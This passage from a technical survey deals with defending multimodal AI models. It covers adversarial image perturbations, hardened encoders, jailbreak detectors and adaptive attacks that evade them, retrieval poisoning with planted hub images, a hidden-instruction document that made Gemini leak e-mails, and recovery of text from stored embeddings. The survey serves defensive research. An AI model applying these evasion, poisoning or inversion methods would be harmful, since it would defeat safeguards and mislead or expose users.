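√150,528 × 4/255 ≈ 6.1,

about 13 times the average certified radius. Spread evenly, a total change of 0.455 allows each value to move by 0.3/255, less than a single step of an ordinary image file.

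Xia and colleagues also attacked the protected encoder directly. At a total change of 0.5, the certificate covered 37.2 percent of pictures, but no attack brought any picture's similarity below 0.5. At a total change of 8, 79.8 percent of pictures stayed above that similarity under one attack, and 5.4 percent did under a stronger one. The damage from the worst possible attack lies somewhere between the damage from the strongest attack tried and the limit set by the certificate, and that range is wide.

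The certificate also does not cover the model's answer. It applies to CLIP's summary embedding, but LLaVA's language model takes the patch embeddings as input. It also relies on 10,000 noisy copies of each picture, while the tests with complete multimodal models used eight to save time. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, instead certify the category of the model's answer, such as harmful or harmless, but not its wording. They find that a hundredth to a thousandth of the usual number of samples is enough, with little loss, if the component that sorts answers into categories has a bounded error rate.

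### What hardening costs on clean pictures

Clean accuracy falls more on some tasks than on others. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, training FARE at 4/255 reduced accuracy from 74.9 to 70.4 percent on ImageNet, from 77.9 to 63.8 percent on identifying car models, and from 62.6 to 18.3 percent on satellite images. LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in pictures fell from 37.1 to 27.6 percent, and its score on questions about whether an object was present fell from 84.5 to 76.3.

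Narrow training data probably explains much of this. ΔCLIP, which was trained on a billion varied pictures, reached 91.7 percent on cars but only 37.8 percent on satellite images. The lower score could be because the training objective itself makes the encoder lose faint detail. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) applied FARE to models that predict how an environment will change, and found that training on pictures from the task mattered. A hospital hardening an encoder for scans would therefore have reason to train it on scans.

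Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how many pictures are hostile. In Cui and colleagues' averages at 2/255, TRAG loses 6.0 points on clean pictures and gains 34.7 on attacked ones. If a share p of pictures carries such an attack, TRAG makes fewer mistakes overall when

34.7p > 6.0(1 − p),

that is, when p exceeds about 15 percent. Few services face so many attacks. But if a mistake on an attacked picture does ten times the damage of an ordinary one, the threshold falls to 1.7 percent. The larger training runs change the calculation more. AdvXLCLIP-L cost LLaVA one point of caption score on clean COCO pictures and gained 89 points at 4/255, so it comes out ahead once about 1 percent of pictures are attacked, even without extra weight on those mistakes.

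### Changes larger than the training budget

An attacker can exceed the ε that the developer chose for training. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested FARE trained at ε = 2/255 and found that accuracy fell from 70.6 percent on clean images to 44.6 percent under attack at 2/255 and 18.6 percent at 4/255. The best transfer attacks on closed models use 16/255.

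At that budget, Wang, Xie and colleagues made LLaVA produce a chosen sentence in 65.0 percent of 60 attempts with FARE and 26.7 percent with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. TeCoA's lower figure may be misleading, because its captions were the least accurate and a model that makes little use of images is hard to control with one. Their own most heavily trained model, which combined ΔCLIP with further training of the whole system at 8/255, produced the chosen sentence in 3.3 percent of attempts.

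Results between these budgets conflict. At 8/255, twice the training budget, Wang, Xie and colleagues' targeted attack succeeded against FARE in 1.7 percent of attempts, but Malik and colleagues found that such attacks largely succeeded. Malik and colleagues ran twice as many attack steps and used different target sentences and a retrained version of FARE. Given this conflict, deployers can't count on protection at 8/255.

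In Xia and colleagues' tests of LLaVA with perturbations of 16/255, smoothing appeared to protect the model better than FARE. Across three attacks, LLaVA correctly captioned at most 3 percent of 100 images with the original CLIP encoder, 18 to 44 percent with FARE, and 63 to 71 percent with smoothing. The attacks had access to the added components but ran in their original configurations, so an attack adapted to the noise that smoothing adds might do more damage.

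Jailbreaks are a partial exception, because hardening the encoder reduced them even when images were altered well beyond the training budget. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA with altered images and counted harmful answers to 40 requests. Without an attack, the original model gave 12 and the model with the FARE encoder gave 13. The counts rose to 24 and 15 with perturbations of up to 16/255, and to 36 and 23 at 64/255. The researchers call this evaluation preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

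### Text that anyone can read

An attack that uses a written instruction in a picture needs no hidden perturbation. The picture counts as clean, so the training objective requires H to reproduce its original embedding, instruction included. Hardening at any ε therefore does not prevent this attack. An encoder that is poor at recognizing text might miss some instructions, but the best hardened encoders recognize text about as well as CLIP. With AdvXLCLIP-H, LLaVA answered 42.3 percent of text questions correctly, against 42.9 percent with the original encoder.

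Attacks on hardened models can produce visible text in the image. When Wang, Xie and colleagues attacked their own models with pixel changes of up to 16/255, parts of the target sentence appeared in the altered images, although the attack only adjusted pixels to lower an error. They suggest adding images with misleading text to the training data but did not test this.

### When the attacker has the hardened encoder

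Schlarmann and colleagues found in a transfer test that the FARE encoder protected LLaVA much better against attacks computed with the original CLIP than against attacks computed with FARE itself. They altered COCO pictures at 4/255 using LLaVA with the original CLIP, which cut that model's caption score to 3.1. LLaVA with FARE scored 105.3 on the same pictures, as high as on clean ones. Its score fell to 40.9 when they computed the attack on the model with FARE.

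FARE's weights are public, so a deployer who installs it should plan for the lower figure. The accuracies under attack given in this section still apply, because those tests already assumed an attacker with the weights. A deployer could train a private variant and force attackers to rely on transfer, but the transfer test used only attacks computed on the original CLIP. Attacks computed on the public FARE might transfer much better to a private variant, as attacks did between near-copies of a model in Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak experiments.

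Anyone who downloads a hardened encoder also has to trust one more model file. Like other fine-tuning, FARE may leave an existing backdoor in place, because it trains the encoder to resist pixel changes of at most ε, and a visible sticker that triggers the backdoor changes pixels by far more.

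## Detectors that read embeddings

Hardening an encoder against hostile images usually makes it somewhat less accurate on all images, though few are hostile. A detector is meant to identify the hostile inputs while leaving the encoder unchanged.

An embedding detector is a function D that takes the embedding E(X) of an input X and returns a score, s = D(E(X)). The deployer sets a threshold, and any input whose score exceeds it triggers an alert. The software can then refuse the input, pass it to a person or process it more carefully.

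Pixel filters check an image's colour values before encoding, text filters check the words the user typed, and output filters check the finished answer. Suppose an applicant hides a pattern in the photo on a CV, and the pattern makes a recruiter's model recommend an interview. Text and output filters have little evidence of the attack, because the typed request, "summarise this CV", is harmless and the recommendation might be justified. A pixel filter finds the pattern only if it differs from ordinary noise. An embedding detector has an advantage here, because the pattern can affect the answer only by changing the embedding.

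### A classifier for pictures and text together

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VLMShield*, built a detector on the public CLIP encoder. It processes a request in four steps:

1. Split the text into overlapping chunks of 75 tokens, because CLIP's text encoder cannot take long prompts.
2. Compute an embedding of 768 numbers for each chunk and average them, giving more weight to chunks that resemble the others.
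3. Append CLIP's summary embedding of the picture, another 768 numbers.
4. Feed all 1,536 numbers to a network with about 2.1 million weights, which estimates the probability that the request is harmless. If this is below 0.5, block the request.

The network was trained on 80 percent of a set of 44,400 examples. The 22,000 harmless examples came from two collections of captioned pictures, and the rest came from a single collection of jailbreaks. A network can do well on such data by detecting which collection an example came from instead of whether it is harmful. Qi and colleagues respond with plots in which jailbreaks from different collections lie close together. The plots are reassuring but inconclusive, because jailbreak collections may share a style that captions lack, and the network could be detecting that style instead of harm.

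The false alarms suggest wording does matter. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary questions about pictures, VLMShield blocked 3.67 percent of requests. One blocked request was for the next step in repairing a punctured tyre, with a repair diagram attached. Qi and colleagues blame the step-by-step phrasing, which harmful requests also use. Adding a few words about the purpose, such as car maintenance, cleared 94.5 percent of the blocked requests, but an attacker can add reassuring words too.

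The weighting in step 2 is another weak point. Suppose a prompt has nine harmless chunks, with a similarity of 0.8 to one another, and one harmful chunk with a similarity of 0.2 to all of them. Each harmless chunk gets a weight of 0.73 and the harmful one 0.2, so the harmful chunk makes up 3 percent of the average instead of the 10 percent it would with equal weights.

### A boundary around harmless prompts

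A classifier trained on known attacks may miss new ones. In *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026) instead modelled harmless prompts and flagged any prompt that did not fit that model. Their detector, HyPE, screens the text that people type into image generators and image search, but does not examine images.

HyPE uses a text encoder whose embeddings lie in hyperbolic space, a curved space that has much more room far from its centre than ordinary space does. In this encoder, harmless prompts tend to lie closer to the centre than harmful ones. HyPE measures the distance d from a prompt's embedding to the centre and flags the prompt if d is greater than a radius R. Training looks for the R that minimises

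½R² + (1/(nν)) Σᵢ max(0, dᵢ − R)

over n harmless prompts. The first term favours a small radius, and the second penalises every harmless prompt that falls outside it. At the minimum, the share of harmless training prompts outside equals νR, so the constant ν largely determines the false alarm rate. Maljkovic and colleagues set ν to 0.0325. With a hypothetical R of 0.6, about 2 percent of the harmless prompts would lie outside.

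HyPE learns only one number, R, and needs no harmful examples to learn it. But the encoder's developers had already trained the encoder on pairs of safe and unsafe examples, so the complete system still depends on harmful examples.

A companion program, HyPS, rewrites flagged prompts. It uses gradients to estimate how much each word contributed to the alert, then deletes the most influential words or replaces them with antonyms, for example "naked" with "clothed". In one version, a language model suggests a safe word when the thesaurus has no antonym. This version keeps more of the meaning than simple deletion, but 65 percent of its rewritten prompts passed HyPE, compared with 85 percent after deletion. A prompt that passes HyPE can still be unsafe. In an image search with 3,702 unsafe captions, the top result was never safe before rewriting and was safe about 49 percent of the time afterwards.

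### How an embedding reacts when the picture changes

A detector that reads one picture embedding at a time can miss an altered picture whose embedding resembles that of an ordinary picture. The closer an attack brings the embedding of a dog photograph to that of a fire hydrant, the harder it is for the detector to tell the altered photograph from an ordinary photograph of a hydrant.

Two designs avoid this by altering the picture and measuring how its embedding changes. Light cropping or blurring leaves a dog recognizable, but it may stop a perturbation from working because the perturbation depends on precise pixel values.

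*DE-FIVE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes 50 copies of a picture and hides randomly chosen parts of each, covering nearly the whole picture. It averages the copies' embeddings and subtracts the original's to measure how hiding those parts changes the embedding. It does the same for 32 known malicious pictures and averages the results. The more closely the change for a new picture resembles this average, the higher the picture's score.

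DE-FIVE also includes a pixel filter. It uses a Fourier transform to separate the picture's coarse and fine detail, then measures how much of the signal is fine detail and how evenly the signal spreads across scales. The filter contributes only 10 or 20 percent of the combined score.

Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, start with a cheap check and run the expensive ones only if a picture fails it:

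1. Make ten copies by cropping, blurring, compressing or hiding some pixels, and encode them together with the original. If the embeddings are similar enough on average, answer as usual.
2. Otherwise, have the multimodal model describe the original and every copy.
3. Compare the eleven descriptions using sentence embeddings. If they agree, return the description of the original.
4. If they disagree, have a larger language model merge them and keep what most of them mention.

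VALD needs no examples of attacks, only clean photographs for setting the thresholds. About 95 percent of clean pictures stop at step 1, which raises the time per picture from 1.8 to 1.9 seconds. A picture that goes through all four steps takes 22.9 seconds. A false alarm therefore adds time but rarely spoils the answer, and captions of clean photographs were as accurate with VALD as without it. The merging can still go wrong. The caption for one photograph of two motorcycles mentioned three, because most of the altered copies had produced that error.

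VALD targets misdescriptions. A written instruction in a picture is usually still legible after a light crop or blur, so VALD would probably treat the picture as clean.

### Detection and false alarm rates

| | VLMShield | HyPE | DE-FIVE | VALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data used to build it | 44,400 requests, half of them attacks (a fifth held back for testing) | harmless text prompts | 32 malicious pictures | clean photographs |
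| Attacks tested | jailbreaks and openly harmful requests, six collections | harmful and disguised text prompts | pictures that inject instructions or jailbreak | three attacks that cause misdescriptions |
| Attacks caught | 97.9–100% | 66–99% | no rate at a fixed threshold | 91–99.9% |
| Harmless inputs flagged | 0–3.7% | 1% of photo captions | no rate at a fixed threshold | 4–7% |
| Added delay | 0.34 s | not reported | not reported | 0.1 s for most clean pictures, up to 21.1 s |
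| Adaptive attack | yes, up to 8.7% passed | yes, up to 88% passed | none | none |

A detector's false alarm rate depends heavily on which harmless inputs the test includes. HyPE flagged about 1 percent of ordinary photo captions. Maljkovic and colleagues instead paired 182 harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar wording, such as a woman in red lingerie dancing with a man. HyPE caught 93 percent of the harmful prompts, but only 68 percent of its alerts were correct, which implies about 80 false alarms, or 44 percent of the harmless prompts.

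Zhong and colleagues report that DE-FIVE reached an AUROC of about 0.95 on LLaVA-1.6, both for injected instructions and for jailbreaks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious picture scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If both sets of scores follow normal curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only half of the malicious pictures at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The test of injected instructions used just 25 harmless pictures, so each false alarm changes the measured rate by 4 percentage points.

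### Probes on the language model's hidden states

A detector can also read the language model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers the model holds for each token after each layer. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state h as input. The simplest probe computes w·h + b, with learned weights w and a constant b, and raises an alert if the result is positive. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can add a probe.

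Probes work well on attacks like those in their training data. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) classified hidden states as coming from harmless requests, refusals or successful jailbreaks, with near-perfect scores in the middle and deep layers. It also found that jailbroken answers often contain safety warnings. This suggests that probes work because the model's internal state can reflect the danger even when the model complies. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes similar patterns across eight text-only models, including models modified to no longer refuse.

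Attacks that a detector did not see in training are a harder test. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of around 0.999 for its detector, LoD, on five kinds of unseen attack across three models. Two older methods that read internal states did better than external detectors on average, but not always on the attack they handled worst, which is the one an informed attacker would choose.

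LoD's training data allow the same kind of shortcut as VLMShield's. According to *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), the unsafe examples describe harmful behaviour and the safe ones are questions that test reasoning about pictures. The two sets differ in much more than harm, so part of the high AUROC could come from those other differences.

The evidence is mixed on whether a probe on the model itself beats a detector with a separate encoder. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) trained detectors on two families of attack and tested them on a third. Detectors that used the attacked model's hidden states did better than those that used embeddings from FLAVA, a separate multimodal model. But Qi and colleagues found that CLIP's embeddings separated harmful from harmless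 requests more clearly than the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL. They looked only at the last layer and compared plots without training a probe, so their result is weak evidence about what a probe on the middle layers could do.

A probe can raise an alert before the model generates any output. *SALLIE* (2026) needs only one pass of the input through the model and covers both text and images. But it also needs reference data from each model it protects, so a deployer who switches models has to rebuild the detector. VLMShield, by contrast, works with any model.

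### One hundred hostile images in a million

Suppose a service receives one million images, of which 100 are hostile. Its detector catches 99 percent of the hostile images and flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, a lower false alarm rate than VALD's.

- Hostile images flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- Harmless images flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts are real, or just under 1 percent. Checking every alert at one minute each would take a person 168 hours.

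Kadvil and colleagues also found that a smaller share of alerts is correct when attacks are rarer. When half of the pictures were attacked, about 96 percent of VALD's alerts were correct. When 5 percent were attacked, the same detector's alerts were correct 57 percent of the time. If 100 pictures in a million were attacked and the false alarm rate were 4 percent, only 0.25 percent of alerts would be correct.

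For half of its alerts to be real, the detector in the example would have to flag no more than about 0.01 percent of harmless images. Confirming a rate that low takes at least 30,000 harmless images with no false alarms, but VALD's main test used only 1,000 clean photographs.

A detector with so many false alarms can still be useful if an alert has mild consequences. Blocking every flagged image would turn away 9,999 legitimate requests, whereas VALD only takes longer to process them. If 5 percent of images go through all its steps, the average time per image rises from 1.8 to about 2.9 seconds. Flagged images are about 100 times as likely to be hostile as the average image, so a slower, more accurate second check could focus on them.

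### A harmless picture with a harmful question

A detector that reads only the image or only the text can miss a request whose danger depends on both. If a user uploads a photograph of rat poison, asking how to use it in a cellar is harmless, but asking "how much of this would go unnoticed in tea?" is dangerous. DE-FIVE and VALD's first check compute their scores from the image alone, so they return the same result for both questions. A text detector like HyPE can't determine whether the question about tea refers to poison or to something harmless, such as honey.

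VLMShield receives both the picture and the text. When Qi and colleagues removed either one, harmful and harmless requests overlapped in their plots. But CLIP encodes the two separately, so the small network has to link a word like "this" to the picture using only a summary of each. A probe on a later layer of the language model has an easier task, because the model has already related the question to the picture.

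A good test would pair the same picture with a harmless and a harmful question, then the same question with a harmless and a harmful picture. A detector that recognises only suspicious pictures or only suspicious wording would fail.

### Pictures unlike the training data

None of the four papers tests medical images, so a hospital cannot tell from them how often a detector would flag its scans. Smaller changes in the data already increase false alarms. VALD, with thresholds set on one collection of everyday photographs, flagged more clean pictures in another. HyPE, which learned its radius from English prompts, flagged about 2 percent of the harmless prompts in its English test set. Judging by the published scores, this rose to 24 percent when the same prompts were translated into Italian and 33 percent in Spanish.

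A modest shift in scores can produce increases of this size. Suppose a deployer sets VALD's first threshold so that 5 percent of clean photographs fail. If X-rays have similarity scores one standard deviation lower on average, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread, 26 percent of clean X-rays will fail. The hospital can correct this by resetting the threshold using its own clean scans. The new threshold would be more lenient, so the hospital would also have to measure how many attacks on scans get through.

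### An attacker who has the encoder and the detector

VLMShield runs on a public version of CLIP. An attacker who also obtains VLMShield's small network can test altered pictures privately and submit only one that passes. They can also compute gradients through the detector to look for a change that misleads the model and keeps the detector's score below the threshold. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the detector, have defeated published detectors that did well against attacks designed without that knowledge.

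HyPE caught 99 percent of harmful prompts when the attack was not designed to evade it, but only 12 percent when the attack put the most emphasis on evasion. Maljkovic and colleagues argue that the prompts which escape have lost most of their harmful meaning. They give examples but did not measure how many of these prompts still produced harmful images. Their paraphrasing test weakens this argument. They used HyPE's decisions to guide a paraphrasing method meant to preserve a prompt's meaning, and the share of harmful prompts HyPE caught fell from 98 percent to between 58 and 67 percent.

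VLMShield appears much stronger, but its test may have been too easy. Attacks that aimed only at evasion got at most 6 percent of requests past it, even when they could alter both the picture and the text. VLMShield classifies embeddings from the same kind of encoder as CLIP, whose classification accuracy Schlarmann and colleagues reduced to zero with changes of at most 2/255. Unaltered text limits what a changed picture can achieve, but changing both also helped little, and a likely explanation is that the attack was poorly optimised.

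Qi and colleagues also calculate the attack's effective success rate in a questionable way. When they hid one harmful chunk among 99 harmless ones, 8.73 percent of requests passed the detector, and 43.8 percent led the model to a harmful answer. They multiply these rates to get 3.82 percent, which is correct only if the requests that pass are as likely to cause harm as the rest. The true figure could be anything up to 8.73 percent. The paper's summary gives a maximum of 1.41 percent, which is lower than several results in its own tables.

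Nobody has published an adaptive attack on VALD, but one of its tests, against M-Attack, suggests what might happen. M-Attack uses cropping while it computes the perturbation. When the defence relied on cropping alone, LLaVA's captions were as bad as with no defence. VALD's full mixture of changes restored most of their accuracy, but M-Attack was not designed against that mixture.

### What a fair evaluation requires

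In a fair evaluation, the attacker has the encoder, the detector and its threshold, and can attack them together. If the defence alters pictures at random, the attack has to account for many random versions. The evaluators should raise the perturbation budget until the attack succeeds. An attack that still fails when it may replace the whole picture with a harmless one is faulty, so its failure is not evidence that the detector is strong.

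An attack should count as successful only if the same input passes the detector and achieves its purpose, which for the tea question means getting an answer someone could use. Multiplying the rate at which inputs pass the detector by the rate at which they achieve their purpose does not measure this.

The test data should include some attacks from families that the detector's developers did not use in training, and harmless inputs that resemble the hostile ones in subject and style. The evaluators should set the threshold in advance, using separate harmless inputs from the service where the detector will run, and report how many attacks the detector catches at that threshold. A hospital would need thousands of its own clean scans to set the threshold, because a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent could still raise no false alarms on 300 scans.

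## Search indexes and stored embeddings

Many pipelines use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a store of images and documents and gives the language model what it finds, along with the user's question. A detector that checks only the user's request can miss hostile material retrieved from the store. Someone who can add an item to the store may change the answers to other people's questions, which is called poisoning. The stored embeddings are also at risk of inversion, in which a person with access to them, such as an intruder or an employee of the hosting company, may be able to reconstruct the original material.

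### How the search ranks items

The deployer computes embeddings for every item in advance and keeps them in an index. When a question arrives, the software computes its embedding, compares it with the stored ones and passes the k most similar items to the language model. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For embeddings of length 1, like those in the earlier cat example, the result equals a·b. Only the order of the scores matters, so a planted item just has to score higher than the genuine items, even if it doesn't closely resemble the question.

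### The gap between images and text

Even matching text and images get low similarity scores, because models like CLIP place text and image embeddings in separate regions. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, measured this gap in ImageBind, a public model that embeds images, text, sound and other inputs.

| Pair | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
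| A random image and the texts | 0.014 |
| A random text and the other texts | 0.219 |
| A random image and the other images | 0.292 |
| An image and its own caption | 0.311 |

An image is thus hardly more similar to its own caption than to an unrelated image. *Mind the Gap* (2022) found a gap of about the same size in models whose embeddings had 64, 128, 256 or 512 dimensions. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to how contrastive training, the method behind CLIP, spreads embeddings in a high-dimensional space, and reports that further training can narrow it. A narrower gap might make poisoning harder by raising the scores of genuine matches, but this is a conjecture.

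Suppose a shop's customers search its photographs by typing text, and someone plants an advertisement (invented scores):

| Query | Best genuine photograph | Planted advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| red bicycle | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| garden chair | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| birthday cake | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The advertisement ranks first every time, which is possible because all the query embeddings lie in the same region. If these embeddings have length 1 and an average similarity of s to one another, their average similarity to the centre of the region is √s. For ImageBind, s is 0.219, which gives 0.47; Zhang and colleagues measured 0.454. An image at the centre would therefore have a higher average similarity to the queries than genuine matches do (0.311), even though it matches no particular query.

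### One picture for thousands of queries

A hub is an item that appears in the results for many unrelated queries. Some hubs occur naturally, but Zhang and colleagues made them deliberately. They altered an image, within a limit of 16/255, to move its embedding towards the average embedding of 100 captions. They then added the image to a gallery of 5,000 photographs and searched the gallery with 25,000 captions.

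Across 100 such images, the planted image ranked first for an average of 85 percent of captions, or more than 21,000. The most frequent natural hub ranked first for 102. The correct photograph ranked first for 10.9 percent of captions, down from 48.4 percent, but stayed in the top ten almost as often as before. A pipeline that passes on ten results would therefore keep most of its genuine evidence, but it would nearly always pass on the planted image too.

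The attacker needs the search model or a closely related one. Hubs computed on three other models ranked first for 77 percent of captions on ImageBind, which has essentially the same visual encoder as one of the three. They ranked first for 0.2 percent on AudioCLIP, which is less closely related. The attack also worked less well on searches that compare images with images, probably because genuine matches score higher there. In an image search application from the database company Pinecone, the hub ranked first for 7.5 percent of queries and reached the top five for 31.7 percent, although the gallery held only 200 photographs.

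### From search results to false answers

A planted item can change an answer only if the system retrieves it and the model then uses it to answer. In *MM-PoisonRAG*, Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested this on 125 questions that two multimodal models could not answer without retrieval. For each question, they planted one false image with a matching caption, such as a white dress when the correct answer was black. LLaVA gave the attackers' answer to 22.4 percent of questions when the attackers had no access to any model in the pipeline, and to 56.8 percent when they used the search model's weights to improve the image's rank.

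A large database offers little protection, because a planted item only has to rank above the best genuine matches for one question. In *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025), Liu, Yuan and colleagues planted five image-text pairs per target question in a database of 481,782 pairs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the attackers' chosen answer up to 98 percent of the time. But the attackers knew the questions in advance, which *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports is true of most such studies. That assumption is realistic for a question like "which phone should I buy?" but less so for a doctor's question about a particular scan.

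Ha and colleagues also tried to corrupt every answer at once. A single planted item reduced accuracy to between 0 and 0.6 percent on one benchmark and to between 1.6 and 23.2 percent on the other. They summarize this as a drop to 0 percent, which is roughly true only of the first benchmark. The attack required the weights of every model in the pipeline. Shereen (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, used a single image to poison systems that search screenshots of document pages, and found that these systems resisted attacks on all questions at once when the attacker had no access to the models.

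### Controls on who may add items

An attack can succeed with a single item, so limiting who may add items helps more than limiting how many each person may add. A hospital can let only a few librarians add to its reference library if it accepts slower updates, but a marketplace cannot restrict additions this way because its sellers supply the photographs.

Ordinary sharing can also bypass such controls. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Noma Security demonstrated that one shared Google Doc with hidden instructions could make Google's Gemini search leak private e-mails and documents. A deployer therefore has to control what enters the index through shared folders and mailboxes as well as through uploads. Keeping outside material in a separate index would limit the damage, but people would then have to search both indexes or miss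 some results.

A trusted contributor can still add a poisoned image unknowingly. The attack in *Vis-Poison* (2026) edits part of a genuine, relevant image and adds no text, so a librarian who checks whether the picture is on topic would probably accept it. The store should also compute all embeddings itself, so that nobody can submit one placed at the centre of the query region.

### Finding items that appear in too many result lists

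Hubs can be detected by how often they appear in search results. Habler and colleagues, mostly at Cisco, built a scanner that runs 10,000 sample queries, records the top 20 results for each and looks for items that appear far more often than the median item. It also checks whether an item appears for many unrelated subjects. In two collections of about 5,000 images, each with ten planted hubs, the ten highest-scoring items included nine of the hubs, and the top 20 included all ten.

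Reviewing 20 items is easy, but larger stores produce many more. Habler and colleagues tested two review rates on a larger collection, and even the smaller rate, 0.1 percent, means reviewing 1,000 items in a store of a million. They suggest reducing this work by investigating only scores above 10. When they tested a million ordinary web passages, none of the flagged passages reached that score, whereas planted hubs had scored 13 to 17 in the earlier tests. The threshold may not carry over between collections of different sizes, because the average number of times an item appears in the results changes. With 10,000 queries, the result lists have 200,000 places, or about 40 per item in a collection of 5,000 but only 0.2 per item in a collection of a million. Planting hubs in the large collection would be a better test.

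The scanner can also miss hubs aimed at a single subject. In a test with ten such hubs and 15 harmless hubs that appeared for all subjects, the harmless ones filled all ten places on the review list. A scan restricted to the targeted subject found all ten planted hubs, but a deployer would have to repeat it for every subject an attacker might choose. An item planted for one question appears in too few result lists to be detected by counting appearances. Habler and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the scanner.

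Another defence, query-bank normalisation, lowers the scores of hubs automatically. It compares an item's score s for the current query with its scores sᵢ for a bank of typical queries. In simplified form, the new score is

e^(βs) / Σᵢ e^(βsᵢ)

where β sets how strongly the method penalises hubs. Suppose β is 20 and the bank has ten queries, one of them about bicycles.

- A genuine bicycle photograph scores 0.30 for the bicycle query and 0 for the others. Its new score is 403 / (403 + 9) ≈ 0.98.
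- The planted advertisement scores 0.45 for all ten, so its new score is 0.10.
- An advertisement aimed only at bicycle queries scores 0.45 for one and 0 for the others. Its new score is above 0.99, so it still beats the genuine photograph.

Zhang and colleagues also found that normalisation works much better against general hubs than against hubs aimed at a cluster of related queries. It cut the share of queries for which general hubs ranked first from 85.1 percent to zero, but targeted hubs still ranked first for 95.3 percent of the queries in their cluster, down from 100 percent. Ordinary searches improved slightly. The method needs a representative query bank and new calculations whenever someone adds an item. If a service runs these calculations only once a night to save money, new hubs go unchecked until the next run.

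### Checking retrieved items with a second model

Some pipelines retrieve several candidates and use a second model, called a reranker, to choose among them. Ha and colleagues used LLaVA to judge whether each of five candidates was relevant to the question. The table shows how often the pipeline gave the attackers' answer.

| Attackers' access | No reranker | Reranker sees the image | Reranker sees image and caption |
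|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 36.8% | 40.0% |
| Weights of the search model | 56.8% | 47.2% | 48.8% |

The reranker made the simpler attack more successful. The false item often ranked below first place, so the pipeline missed it when it used only the top result. The reranker received the top five results and chose the false item because it looked relevant. With 125 questions, the margin of error is about 9 points, so the smaller improvement in the second row may be due to chance. Reranking adds five model calls per question, and it did not improve accuracy when there was no attack (59.2 percent without a reranker, 51.2 and 56.8 percent with one).

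Checking relevance does not help detect planted items, because the attacker designs them to be relevant. Checking whether an image matches its caption does not help either, because the false caption accurately describes the false image. Ha and colleagues used CLIP for this second check, with a threshold that flagged 5 percent of harmless items, and it caught none of the planted ones. Flagging items at random at the same rate would have caught 5 percent of them.

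A second search model from an unrelated family might catch general hubs, since they transferred poorly to AudioCLIP, but an attacker who knew both models could compute a hub that works on both. Detecting false facts requires comparing them with other sources. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) describes the decision as whether to trust the retrieved text, the images, both or neither. Comparing sources takes more computation than judging relevance, and it can't establish whether a claim is true when the store has only one source on a subject or the attacker has planted several that agree.

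### Recovering a document from its index

Companies sometimes keep only embeddings and delete the originals, for example to comply with data minimisation policies. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) warns that these companies may still be storing recoverable text. A search index can contain a lot of information about each document. In *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) studied a public model that stores an average of 1,241 embeddings per page, each with 320 numbers. The total is about 397,000 numbers per page, roughly a tenth as many as in the page image.

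They trained an image generator on 683,000 public pages and their embeddings, then used it to reconstruct 2,000 other pages from their embeddings. To test whether a reconstruction identified its source, they used the reconstruction to search 19,252 pages. The last row shows how well an attacker would do by substituting the most similar public page, which shares some common words with the original.

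| Stored embeddings | Words recovered | Source page ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and in order | 47.4% | 98.4% |
| Merged to a third as many | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Shuffled | 8.4% | 3.8% |
| Shuffled, with the order restored by the attacker | 23.1% | 93.5% |
| Comparison: most similar public page | 23.4% | 19.9% |

In part of one statistical table, selected as an illustration, the generator reproduced 59 of 60 numbers exactly. It wrote the other as −53 instead of 58, and an attacker could not have told which number was wrong. How much leaks depends on the search model. With a second search model, the attack recovered only 7.9 percent of words, though 70.2 percent of reconstructions still identified their source.

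A single embedding per image holds less detail but can still reveal the subject. In *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) translate an embedding into the space of a model the attacker controls, look up the nearest descriptive tags and have a language model turn them into a caption. The translation is one matrix W, chosen to minimise ‖E_A − E_V W‖², where E_V and E_A hold the victim's and attacker's models' embeddings of the same images. The attacker therefore needs some images whose stored embeddings are known, but not the victim's encoder. Chen and colleagues report that the method recovered meaning from embeddings made by Gemini, Cohere, Nomic and CLIP models.

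For text, attackers may not need such pairs. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated text embeddings between models without matched examples, well enough to infer sensitive facts about the documents. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) reports a leakage rate above 80 percent on a collection of company e-mails for every encoder tested.

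### Protecting embeddings like the originals

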